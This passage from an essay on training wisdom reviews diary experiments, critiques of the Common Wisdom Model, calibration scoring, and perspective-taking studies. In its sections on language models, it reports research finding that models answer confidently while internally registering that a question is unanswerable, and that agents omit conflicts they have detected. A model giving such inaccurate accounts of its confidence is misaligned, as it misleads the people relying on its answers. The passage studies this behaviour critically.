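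In the first experiment, 149 people kept a diary for four weeks. More than half were students, and the average age was 22. At the end of each day, participants described a social event and their thoughts about it. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to write in the third person, so that someone called Chris would write "Chris thinks" or "Chris feels", and the other 72 to write "I". A week before the diary and a week after it, everybody came to the laboratory and wrote about a recent conflict, with no instruction about pronouns. Raters scored these accounts without knowing the hypothesis or which group each writer had been in.

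Wise reasoning rose by 0.13 points in the third-person group, after an adjustment for the uneven spread of scores, and hardly changed in the first-person group (0.02). The difference between these changes was statistically significant but small (*r* = 0.084, where 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect relationship). It remained when the researchers adjusted for how much people wrote, which matters because a longer paragraph has more room for themes. In the third-person group, intellectual humility, considering other perspectives and searching for a resolution all improved, but recognising change and searching for a compromise didn't.

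This evidence is weaker than it looks. After the training, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.32). The third-person group appears to have started slightly lower and ended slightly higher, so some of its improvement may have been a drift back towards the average. The researchers registered their predictions before scoring the paragraphs but after they had begun collecting data. Only 120 of the 149 participants came to the final session.

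The second experiment dealt with some of these problems. It lasted a week, recruited 406 people online, and added a third group who kept a diary without instructions about pronouns. This time all three groups improved, the third-person group by 0.31 points, the first-person group by 0.16 and the group without instructions by 0.13. Afterwards the third-person group scored significantly higher than either of the others, with an effect size of 0.08 for each comparison. The type of diary therefore explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in final scores.

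People who kept an ordinary diary improved close to half as much as the third-person group. Keeping a diary may make people wiser, or they may have done better because they had taken the test before. Neither experiment had a group without a diary, so they can't separate these explanations. The second experiment tested people only a day after the training ended, so it gives no evidence that the effect lasts.

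Grossmann and colleagues describe the effects as small to moderate and typical of psychology, and say that confidence in the findings must wait for independent replication. Other teams have since retested Solomon's paradox, but there still seems to be no independent replication of the diary experiments, and no meta-analysis that would settle the size of the effect. For now, two experiments from one research group support the claim that this training raises scores.

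The results also give some support to the claim about transfer. The final conflict was new, and nobody prompted participants to distance themselves. But it was the same sort of problem as those in the diary, and participants responded in the same way, by writing about it. Grossmann and colleagues point out that earlier research on training general thinking skills has had trouble extending its effects to new situations. They leave open whether their method would help with political conflicts, conflicts between groups, or financial decisions. In another of their experiments, talking about oneself in the third person to impress other people didn't bring the same benefit, which suggests that changing the pronoun isn't enough by itself.

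Neither experiment tested whether people made better decisions. The closest evidence is a supplementary result from the first, in which participants forecast how they would feel towards someone close to them after a conflict and later reported how they did feel. According to Grossmann and colleagues, distancing and growth in wise reasoning were associated with a closer match between the two. This is much better evidence than a count of themes, because a forecast can be checked against what happened. A follow-up a month later also found warmer feelings towards close others in conflicts, though this may not always be wise, since some people deserve less warmth.

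Other studies measure outcomes without training anyone. Grossmann and Brienza cite one in which Americans with a wiser outlook gained more in positive emotion and life satisfaction over 20 years. Wisdom might have caused these gains, but so might many other lasting differences between people. Experiments on wise reasoning and cooperation come closer to measuring behaviour, although their results may reflect what people want as much as how well they think.

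The diary method also gave people no feedback. Nobody scored the diarists or told them whether they had understood their quarrels correctly. The experiments suggest that people can change a habit of attention by practising it, but they give no reason to think that different learners would converge on the same skill because the facts corrected them. To test that, researchers would have to ask people to predict, for example, how the other person in a quarrel will describe it, and then show them what that person wrote.

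### Can metacognition be the core without emotion?

Even with better training, these skills might not be the right thing to train. Judith Glück, a psychologist at the University of Klagenfurt who has studied wisdom for more than twenty years, writes in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* (2020) that she could probably respond to someone's life problem in a way that raters would score as wise. Yet in family conflicts and endless meetings, she admits, she sometimes yells and slams doors, or at least wants to. Her example suggests that acting wisely takes more than perspectival metacognition and moral grounding.

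Glück accepts that both are at the core of wisdom, but objects that the Common Wisdom Model describes wise *reasoning*, especially in the laboratory, and leaves out much of what people need to behave wisely. A man who discovers that his wife is having an affair has to deal with shame and anger before he can use any skill at seeing her side. Solomon's paradox supports her objection. People reason less wisely about infidelity when they imagine it happening to them than to someone else, and actually experiencing it would presumably impair their reasoning more. When she wrote, no study had put people into real difficulties to see how wisely they acted.

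Glück adds that emotion can interfere with the reasoning itself. A mother who quarrels with her teenage daughter can blame puberty, or she can ask how she contributed to the argument, which may hurt. In research with Nic Weststrate, Glück found that people who explored painful experiences in order to understand them tended to score higher on wisdom, while those who looked for a happy ending tended to have greater well-being. If intellectual humility hurts, people will have a reason to avoid it even if they know how to be humble.

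Grossmann and colleagues replied to Glück and other critics later in 2020. According to Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021), in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, Grossmann's group said the critics had not made clear which emotional aspects were missing. If the critics meant controlling one's emotions, the group argued, perspectival metacognition already covers that, and if they meant empathy, that is more or less the same as perspective-taking. In the survey underlying the model, no researcher had considered emotional intelligence sufficient for wisdom, and only a few had considered it necessary.

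The survey result looks less decisive beside an earlier survey cited by Glück, in which 30 experts rated the importance of 47 characteristics for wisdom from 1 to 9. Recognising the limits of one's knowledge scored highest at 8.8, but empathy scored 8.3 and emotional regulation 8.0. The experts may have been more willing to call emotion important than necessary.

As Glück had anticipated, including emotional control in metacognition also makes the component so broad that its name no longer describes it well. It becomes harder to measure too, because a calm paragraph written in a laboratory shows little about whether the writer can keep her temper at home. Treating empathy as perspective-taking is even less convincing, because a con artist may know exactly how frightened his victim is and feel nothing for her.

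Glück and Weststrate later proposed a model that combines much of both positions. In it, knowledge, metacognition and self-reflection contribute to wise behaviour, but their effect depends on concern for others, emotion regulation and a willingness to explore difficult experiences. Training in perspective-taking might then help someone who stays calm a great deal but barely help someone who is furious. The small average effect in the diary experiments could be a mix of both results. The model is still a proposal, and testing it would require measuring how people behave in real conflicts. Part of the objection also wouldn't apply to a reasoner that never got angry, since it would have no anger to control.

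### Can it be the core without a motive?

Kristjánsson and colleagues make a different objection, based on Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. They call perspectival metacognition "inert, unmotivated, and unmotivating". A manager may understand how a decision will look to each of her employees and still have no reason to treat them fairly. Something else has to motivate her, and in the Common Wisdom Model only moral aspirations could do that.

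They find these aspirations too vague for the job. The model includes balancing one's own interests with other people's, but doesn't specify how. One could do so out of a sense of justice, out of loyalty to a group, by enforcing legal rights, or by trading favours, and these lead to different decisions. If two brothers inherit a house that one of them has looked after for ten years, justice may favour giving him the larger share, whereas the law may give each of them half.

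In their own model, a wise person notices what matters morally in a situation, weighs conflicting virtues, has an idea of what makes a life go well, and brings her emotions into line with reason. The idea of a good life supplies some of the motivation they think metacognition lacks. Aristotle had a separate word, *deinotes* (cleverness), for skill at reaching any goal, good or bad, and he thought it praiseworthy only when the goal was good.

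This distinction creates a difficulty for anyone who says that perspectival metacognition is both value-neutral and the core of wisdom. A value-neutral skill is very close to what Aristotle called cleverness, so the stronger the case that the skills are neutral, the more reason Kristjánsson and colleagues have to say that they aren't wisdom. One can reasonably answer that the core of wisdom need not be the whole of it, but that means giving up the idea that a person with the skills and no decent aims would be wise.

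Grossmann and colleagues published their reply a year before this critique, so it answers only earlier versions of the complaint. In it, they try to clarify what morality means for wisdom and how the moral and metacognitive components are related. According to Kristjánsson and colleagues, they also acknowledge that the model mainly concerns wise thinking in context, not behaviour, which partly concedes the point about motivation. Grossmann has separately admitted that the model's moral grounding "remains underspecified". His co-authors disagree about how to repair it. Ardelt wants to add compassionate love, while Brienza doubts whether wisdom needs moral grounding, even in theory. Of the group, Brienza therefore seems closest to the view that the thinking skills are enough.

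Kristjánsson and colleagues have some evidence for their alternative from a pilot study, in which their measure of *phronesis* was related to a separate measure of prosociality, their stand-in for moral behaviour. But their measure includes moral sensitivity and moral aims, so it ought to predict moral behaviour, and they recognise that their argument risks being circular. They don't claim to have shown that their model predicts conduct better than the Common Wisdom Model, but they recommend testing this.

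Research on Solomon's paradox offers a little independent support for their view of motivation. Huynh and colleagues found that people who cared strongly about being virtuous rated wise strategies as equally useful for their own conflicts and for a friend's. This may be because they were more willing to apply their thinking skills when they themselves might be wrong, not because their skills were better.

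## Learning to recognise uncertainty

The people who kept diaries about their quarrels never found out whether they had understood them correctly, but a weather forecaster can check her forecasts every day. After a few hundred forecasts, she can compare the chances of rain she gave with how often it rained. Her confidence is well calibrated if it rained on about 70 per cent of the days when she gave a 70 per cent chance, on about 20 per cent of the days when she gave a 20 per cent chance, and so on.

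Calibration has the clearest ground truth of any skill psychologists include in wise reasoning, so if learners with different goals converge on any of these skills, they should converge on this one. It belongs with the easily checked kind of metacognition that Johnson and colleagues distinguish from the perspectival kind, but knowing the limits of one's knowledge requires calibration in messy situations too.

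### Why honest confidence gets the best score

A learner needs a score that she can't improve by exaggerating or understating her confidence. The usual choice is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in a meteorology journal in 1950. It is the squared difference between the learner's stated confidence and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

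Suppose Daphne, the cardiologist, is 70 per cent confident that her patient has a certain condition. She could say so, or she could say 50 per cent to protect herself or 100 per cent to impress her colleagues.

| Confidence she reports | Penalty if she is right | Penalty if she is wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

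Honesty wins, and it would win with any other numbers. If her true confidence is *p* and she reports *q*, her expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on what she reports. The term before it is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Many reasonable-looking scores don't have it. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, Daphne would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70 per cent and only 0.30 by saying 100. She would learn to claim certainty about anything she thought more likely than not.

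So far this shows only that Daphne has no reason to misreport her confidence, but her confidence might be wrong. The same algebra applies if *p* is how often she is right. If she sincerely says 90 per cent in cases where she is right 70 per cent of the time, her average penalty is 0.25. She can reduce it to 0.21 by learning to say 70 per cent, and the correction would be the same whether a doctor was kind or cruel.

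Two calibrated people can give different forecasts because they may know different things. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Her average Brier penalty is 0.21, while a forecaster who could tell them apart would get close to zero. The Brier score therefore depends on knowledge as well as calibration, and a better score doesn't by itself show which of them improved.

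### Tests that reward guessing

Most exams give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, without measuring how confident the student is. A student with a one in ten chance of being right expects a tenth of a point from guessing and nothing from leaving the question blank, so she should guess.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models, which often hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible falsehoods. When the researchers asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They prove that "I don't know" is never the best response on a test that marks it the same as an error, whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten popular language-model tests they examined graded answers this way.

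Kalai and colleagues trace the problem through two stages of training. A model first learns to predict text, and training scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the words that came next. This is also a proper scoring rule. If a model gave its most likely outputs too much probability overall, it could improve its score by lowering those probabilities, and training would push it to do so until the change stopped helping. Kalai and colleagues offer this as a reason why models are often well calibrated after the first stage. They reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage and less so after the later training.

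But a well-calibrated model can still make false statements. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model at this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by declining to answer, and the second stage of training could teach it to do that. But developers want their models to do well on popular tests, where guessing improves their scores. The evidence for this part of the argument is a proof about incentives and a count of tests, which make the explanation plausible but don't show that changing how the tests are scored would change the models.

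The obvious remedy is to take away points for mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points, and "I don't know" earns 0. Someone with confidence *p* expects *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). When *k* is 1, the threshold is 0.5, so Daphne should answer at 70 per cent confidence and can expect to gain 0.4 of a point. When *k* is 3, the threshold rises to 0.75. She would then expect to lose 0.2 of a point by answering, and should abstain. Kalai and colleagues recommend printing the threshold in the question itself. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 per cent, but their own formula gives 3.)

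Daphne can use the patient's test results to check whether 70 was the right number, but not to decide whether *k* should be 1 or 3. That depends on how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than no diagnosis, and a patient who dreads surgery may disagree about this with a manager who wants to shorten the waiting list. Two doctors with the same well-calibrated confidence could act differently, one giving a diagnosis and the other withholding one, without either being wrong about the facts.

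Kalai and colleagues recognise that the ideal penalty for an error would reflect the harm it might do, which varies with the use and the user. They argue that if every question states the confidence required to answer it, one model could be the best at every threshold. The model would estimate its confidence, and someone else would judge how much an error matters. This works well for exams, but in ordinary life nobody states the threshold. A woman who is 70 per cent sure that her brother's business will fail has to decide for herself how sure she should be before she tells him. We would expect a wise person to make that decision well, but it can't be learned by training on the Brier score.

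### Training a model to state its confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the score changes the model. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers also asked the model to state its confidence, and subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward.

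Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake, because a model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state zero confidence in it, and be perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods allowed this. Their reward, which combines correctness and calibration, removes the incentive to do it. A calibrated answer with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, so the answer most likely to be right always earns the most. Not all other proper scoring rules would ensure this. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, and a deliberately wrong one with zero confidence would earn 0.

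They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions whose answers required combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then measured its calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They also tested the model on six sets of questions unlike those it had trained on.

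| Model | Accuracy, practised task | Calibration error, practised task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The usual reward taught the model to answer better but not to recognise when it was wrong. The model got 37 per cent of the practised questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, the result expected from a model that claimed near certainty about everything. Its stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on the practised task and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

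Damani and colleagues tested whether a reminder to think about uncertainty would be enough. When they told the model trained with the usual reward to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of just 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis. Feedback therefore reduced error much more than an instruction to reflect did. This is strong evidence that feedback can train at least one of the skills, although it comes from small models and question-answering tasks.

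The skill only partly transferred. On the unfamiliar tasks the calibration error was 0.21, about half what it had been before training but seven times the error on the practised task. When Damani and colleagues trained the model on mathematics instead, the error was 0.10 in mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere. They say that error in new fields often remains high, and that the model could still state high confidence in two contradictory answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) describes a newer method that uses the same combination of rewards and also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

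Transfer is likely to be difficult. Calibration is a match between a degree of confidence and how often judgements made with that confidence turn out true in a particular set of cases, so it can change when the cases do. Daphne may have learned from hundreds of patients how often she is right about cardiology when she feels fairly sure. She has no such record for house prices, where the same feeling may be much less reliable.

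### People in forecasting tournaments

The best-known evidence about people comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a head of government leaving office by a certain date, and the organisers calculated their Brier scores once the outcome was known. In 2016 Welton Chang, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and a colleague reported on a training module that took less than an hour and taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened. The training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent compared with an untrained group's, and practice also improved accuracy.

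This gain is modest, but impressive for an hour's teaching. Unlike the gains in the diary experiments, it didn't depend on raters, because a trained forecaster got a better score only if she assigned higher probabilities to what happened. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better calibration and how much from better information. It also doesn't measure the effect of receiving scores, because the untrained forecasters received them too.

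### How well calibrated are recent models?

The answer depends a great deal on the questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, kept private so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. Some needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for something a model had almost no means of finding out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Choosing at random among the four options and always stating 25 per cent confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

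The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though we can't conclude much about people in general from one volunteer. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The best models were, if anything, too cautious about the unknowable questions, since they stated 25 per cent confidence but guessed correctly more often than that.

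Models released later in 2026 have not all done as well on harder work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 per cent confidence on average but was right about 82 per cent of the time. When the relevant evidence was buried, it stated at least 90 per cent confidence in 118 of 123 answers. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Such a large difference between two leading models of similar age suggests that making models more capable does not inevitably make them overconfident.

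The most demanding test used unsolved problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then spent about three weeks working on them. After the researchers removed conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, 87 were left. The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled nine. A proof-checking program verified the solutions, although some of the proofs assume certain geometric facts.

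The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every conjecture a 50 per cent chance, or the roughly 0.09 by giving each a 10 per cent chance. Its ratings were still useful for ranking the conjectures. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the model had given the solved one the higher probability about 71 per cent of the time. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures that it had rated at 75 per cent or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use the ratings to decide which problem to try first, but not to estimate her chances of solving it.

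The model's overconfidence probably looks worse here than it is across mathematics as a whole, because the model chose problems it was confident about. Those will tend to be problems whose difficulty it has underestimated, just as a builder who bids for many jobs will tend to win the ones he has priced too low. The overconfidence is still not harmless, because people also decide what to attempt by how confident they feel.

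In all these tests, the researchers asked for a number. Most users don't, and have to judge from the wording whether a model is unsure. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models used a hedge such as "probably" or "I think" in 25 per cent of their wrong answers and 11 per cent of their right ones. Of the answers without a hedge, 40 per cent were wrong. Some questions left out what they were referring to, so the models had to guess. The models said what they were assuming, or that something was missing, in only 27 of 471 attempts at these questions.

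### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

Some questions can't be answered well as they stand. A dog owner might ask how much of a drug to give if the vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but forget to mention the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions lacked necessary information, some rested on a false assumption, and some had answers that nobody knows. A model received credit if it declined to answer, pointed out the problem, or expressed uncertainty.

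Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Reasoning models, which have had extra training in working through a problem at length before answering, did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and found that the extra training reduced appropriate abstention by 24 per cent on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics, where the training made the models more accurate. When one of the reasoning models was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose further but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. This is what we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument, since the usual training of reasoning models rewards correct answers and gives no reward for admitting ignorance.

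The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not describe current ones. ConfidenceBench, by contrast, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 was better calibrated at its standard and high levels of reasoning effort (Brier scores of 0.117 and 0.121) than at its low level (0.141). The two results are compatible. Longer reasoning may help a model give an accurate confidence estimate when prompted for one, while training that rewards only answers makes it less likely to indicate unprompted that it can't answer.

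Some evidence suggests that reasoning models detect the problem but answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed doubt in their written reasoning, then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but don't indicate this in their answers. If so, what looks like missing self-knowledge is partly a learned habit of answering, which might be fairly easy to remove by changing what training rewards.

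However, some questions in AbstentionBench have no neutral ground truth. Whether a question about a dog's medicine omits the dog's weight is a matter of fact, but the collection also includes subjective questions and moral dilemmas, which are labelled as questions a model should not answer definitively. Someone who thinks a particular dilemma has a right answer would mark a cautious reply as evasive. Training a model to abstain on those questions would teach it the labeller's view of ethics.

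*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) looked for the same gap in agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search over many steps. The study tested five agents on tasks where the evidence contradicted something the underlying model already "believed", or where two sources contradicted each other. Another AI model then read the record of each attempt and judged whether the agent had noticed the conflict, tried to resolve it, and admitted any remaining uncertainty in its final answer.

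The more accurate the agents were on a task, the less often they admitted uncertainty when they were wrong. On Sun and colleagues' fitted trend line, the rate fell from about 38 per cent at the lowest accuracy to under 10 per cent at the highest. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was very good at detecting conflicts but often didn't mention them in its wrong answers. The study covered only five agents and a few sets of tasks, so the trend could partly reflect differences between the tasks.

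With a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts, an agent built on GPT-5 admitted uncertainty in 60.7 per cent of its wrong answers on one set of research questions, up from 1.6 per cent. Its accuracy fell from 30.1 to 23.2 per cent. Most other combinations of agent and task showed the same trade-off.

The measure of admitted uncertainty is calculated only from wrong answers, so an agent that added a disclaimer to everything it wrote would score 100 per cent. A large rise might therefore reflect better judgement or just more disclaimers. The fall in accuracy may also matter less than it seems, since an agent that stops making wild guesses will lose the few that happened to be right. To tell whether the instruction improved the agent's judgement, we would need to know how often it also expressed doubt about its correct answers.

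### When the answer comes late or never

The forecasters in the tournaments and the models in these experiments received the answers fairly soon, an advantage people often lack in their own lives. Willa, who advised her quarrelling children to compromise, could estimate the probability that they would still be on speaking terms in ten years, but she would get only one result per decade. Even in a long life, she would see too few results to learn whether events she considered 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time.

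One can sometimes replace a question that takes years to answer with one that takes weeks. A conjecture may stay open for centuries, but Khaitan and colleagues could score their model within weeks because they asked whether the model would settle each conjecture, then counted those it had settled by 1 September. Willa could predict whether both children will come to dinner next month. The answer would give her feedback, but on a slightly different subject. If the children come out of politeness and stop speaking five years later, she will have learned the wrong lesson.

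Practising on questions that resolve quickly might still help with those that resolve slowly if calibration transferred well. In Damani and colleagues' experiments it transferred only partly, and all the questions had known answers. There seems to be no direct evidence on how well calibration transfers from questions that resolve in weeks to questions that resolve in decades, and collecting it would take decades. The argument for convergence is therefore strong for doctors, weather forecasters and others who see many results, but much weaker for someone deciding whether to emigrate.

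### Calibration and humility

Psychologists and philosophers usually take intellectual humility to include more than accurate confidence, such as admitting one's limits to other people, looking for the evidence one lacks, and listening to those who disagree. A surgeon might be right in 95 per cent of the cases where he says he is 95 per cent sure, which would give him an excellent Brier score, and still humiliate any nurse who questions him. A calibrated person may also be content to stay ignorant. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster can be calibrated by giving a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning without looking at the sky.

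Humility is also easily confused with low confidence. If Daphne is right nine times out of ten but keeps saying she is 60 per cent sure, she scores worse, just as an overconfident person would, and her patients may go without treatment they need. In the Aristotelian tradition, a virtue lies between two faults, here arrogance and excessive self-doubt. Outcomes show where the middle is for stated confidence, but not how much time Daphne should give to a colleague who is probably wrong, or whether she should admit her doubts to a frightened patient the night before an operation. Those decisions depend partly on what she owes to other people.

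Sun and colleagues say that their measures cover only part of humility, and leave out resisting pressure to agree, turning down tasks that a model lacks the tools for, and stating calibrated confidence about quantities. Feedback can teach some of these skills, since a model that accepts a task beyond its abilities will usually fail at it. It is harder to see what would correct the surgeon. He makes accurate predictions and his patients recover, so his results give him no reason to treat the nurses better.

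## Learning to take other people's perspectives

The surgeon who humiliates his nurses may also be wrong about them. He may believe they admire his high standards when several of them are looking for other jobs. He won't discover this mistake from his record of correct diagnoses, but he might by talking with the nurses, if they trusted him enough to be honest.

Perspective-taking means working out how a situation looks to someone else, but people use the term for at least three activities: predicting what another person believes or wants, looking for views one is missing, and giving those views weight in a decision. These activities differ in whether anyone can check the result and whether a grader can score it without making a value judgement.

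Prediction does well on both counts. If a woman predicts that her father wants to sell his house, she can ask him, and her brother would have to mark her prediction the same way even if he hopes to inherit the house. Her father's answer could be wrong. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, point out that people are often wrong when they explain their own mental processes. But what people say about their conscious beliefs and attitudes is still the best predictor of what they will do.

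We can partly score how well someone seeks out other people's views by how much it improves their predictions. Suppose the woman is 60 per cent sure that her father wants to sell. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she talks to his best friend, she might become 90 per cent sure or only 30 per cent sure, with equal chances. Her expected penalty would then be the average of 0.09 and 0.21, which is 0.15. If she asks her father and he answers honestly, it falls to zero. The drop in penalty measures how much her enquiries helped with one prediction, but not whether she was trying to predict the right thing. For example, a planner could become excellent at predicting what drivers want from a new road without ever asking the people whose gardens it will cross.

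No fact alone can settle how much weight to give each view. The woman may know for certain that her father wants to stay and her brother wants the money, and still have to decide whose wish matters more.

### Imagining and asking

Most people expect that imagining someone else's perspective helps them understand that person. Eyal and colleagues described tests of understanding to 336 people. About 68 per cent predicted that participants who tried to imagine the other person's perspective would do better than those who simply took the test. Only 16 per cent predicted that they would do worse.

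The researchers then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants tried to name strangers' emotions from photographs, spot fake smiles or detect lies. In most of the others, they predicted the opinions or tastes of a partner or a stranger. The researchers told some participants to adopt the other person's perspective "as if you were that person" and gave a control group no such instruction.

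Participants reported following the instruction to imagine the other person's perspective, but it didn't make them more accurate. Across all 25 experiments, those who imagined it did slightly worse, by 0.23 of a standard deviation (95 per cent interval 0.13 to 0.32). The effect varied between experiments. In one test of fake smiles, imagining the other person's perspective reduced accuracy, but in a repeat of the same test it improved accuracy. It is therefore safer to conclude that imagining another's perspective doesn't reliably improve accuracy than that it reduces it.

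Imagining did make people less egocentric. In one task, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container, and her sister moves it to a red one while Vicki is outside. People who know about the move tend to overestimate the chance that Vicki will look in the red container, and instructing them to imagine her perspective reduced this error. But relying less on one's own view helps only when the other person's view is different. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which married people would have predicted their spouse's preferences better by assuming that the spouse felt exactly as they did.

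The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. In each of 104 couples, together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements, but the partner answered in words rather than ratings.

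| What the predictor did | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any method they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Someone who picked ratings at random would get about three right. The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but the people who imagined did significantly worse on another measure, the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. Those who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. The survey statements were largely unrelated to each other, so asking may teach people more in ordinary life. For example, a woman who learns what her husband thinks of church weddings can guess something about his view of church funerals.

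The participants had little idea which methods worked. Every group was very overconfident, and people's estimates of their own scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people judge other minds, likewise concludes that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method. This may help to explain why couples can live together for years and still predict each other badly. They seldom find out about their mistakes. The experiments tested an instruction, not practice with feedback, so they don't rule out that people can learn to predict better.

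The results are a problem for measures of wise reasoning that give people credit for considering other perspectives. The evidence suggests that trying to imagine a perspective doesn't usually lead to understanding it, so these measures are probably not a good way to measure understanding. High scores may still indicate something useful, such as being less self-centred.

Taking another person's perspective can mislead people even in conflicts, the situations these measures concern, where one might expect a less egocentric guess to be better because people usually disagree. Eyal and colleagues describe a study of competitive negotiations in which people who took their opponents' perspective overestimated how selfish the opponents would be.

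### Does wisdom need theory of mind?

Lees and Young raised a related objection to the Common Wisdom Model. They argue that the model needs theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe, want and feel. The model leaves this ability out of perspectival metacognition, which they read as covering only thinking about one's own thinking.

Lees and Young discuss one of the model's own examples, in which a traveller must catch a train to deliver the rings to a friend's wedding but can only get a ticket by stealing one from a distracted and apparently wealthy stranger. According to the model, an unwise person would just apply the rule that stealing is wrong, while a wiser one would also consider loyalty to the friend. Lees and Young ask how the traveller would realise that loyalty was at stake. She might imagine how her friend would feel if she didn't arrive, or remember how people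 reacted when she let them down before, but both require theory of mind. Otherwise she would need to have learned about loyalty from something like a book, and it would be one more rule to apply. They add that weighing two values isn't in itself thinking about thinking, since people do the same when they weigh taste against health in a fast-food restaurant.

Lees and Young also argue that wise and unwise people may differ in how often they reflect on their own thinking, whereas people's theory of mind varies more in accuracy than in how often they use it. If so, a measure that records only whether someone considered another person's view will miss most of the difference between people. In 2020 they knew of no research on whether people who score well on wisdom measures judge others more accurately, and called for studies of this question.

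When Grossmann's group presented the model, they justified the separation by citing preliminary evidence that the perspective-taking studied by wisdom researchers is distinct from theory of mind. In their reply to critics, Grossmann and colleagues also address "jingle-jangle fallacies", the mistakes of using one word for two things or two words for one. "Perspective-taking" is an obvious candidate for such a mistake. But the group reportedly views empathy as more or less perspective-taking, and Lees and Young count empathy as part of theory of mind, so the group's view would bring some theory of mind back into the model.

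Anyone looking for a trainable core of wisdom has good reason to side with Lees and Young, because inferences about what other people think have a ground truth. Without these inferences, the core would mostly be a readiness to consider that others may see things differently, and Eyal and colleagues' results suggest that this readiness isn't enough to make people accurate.

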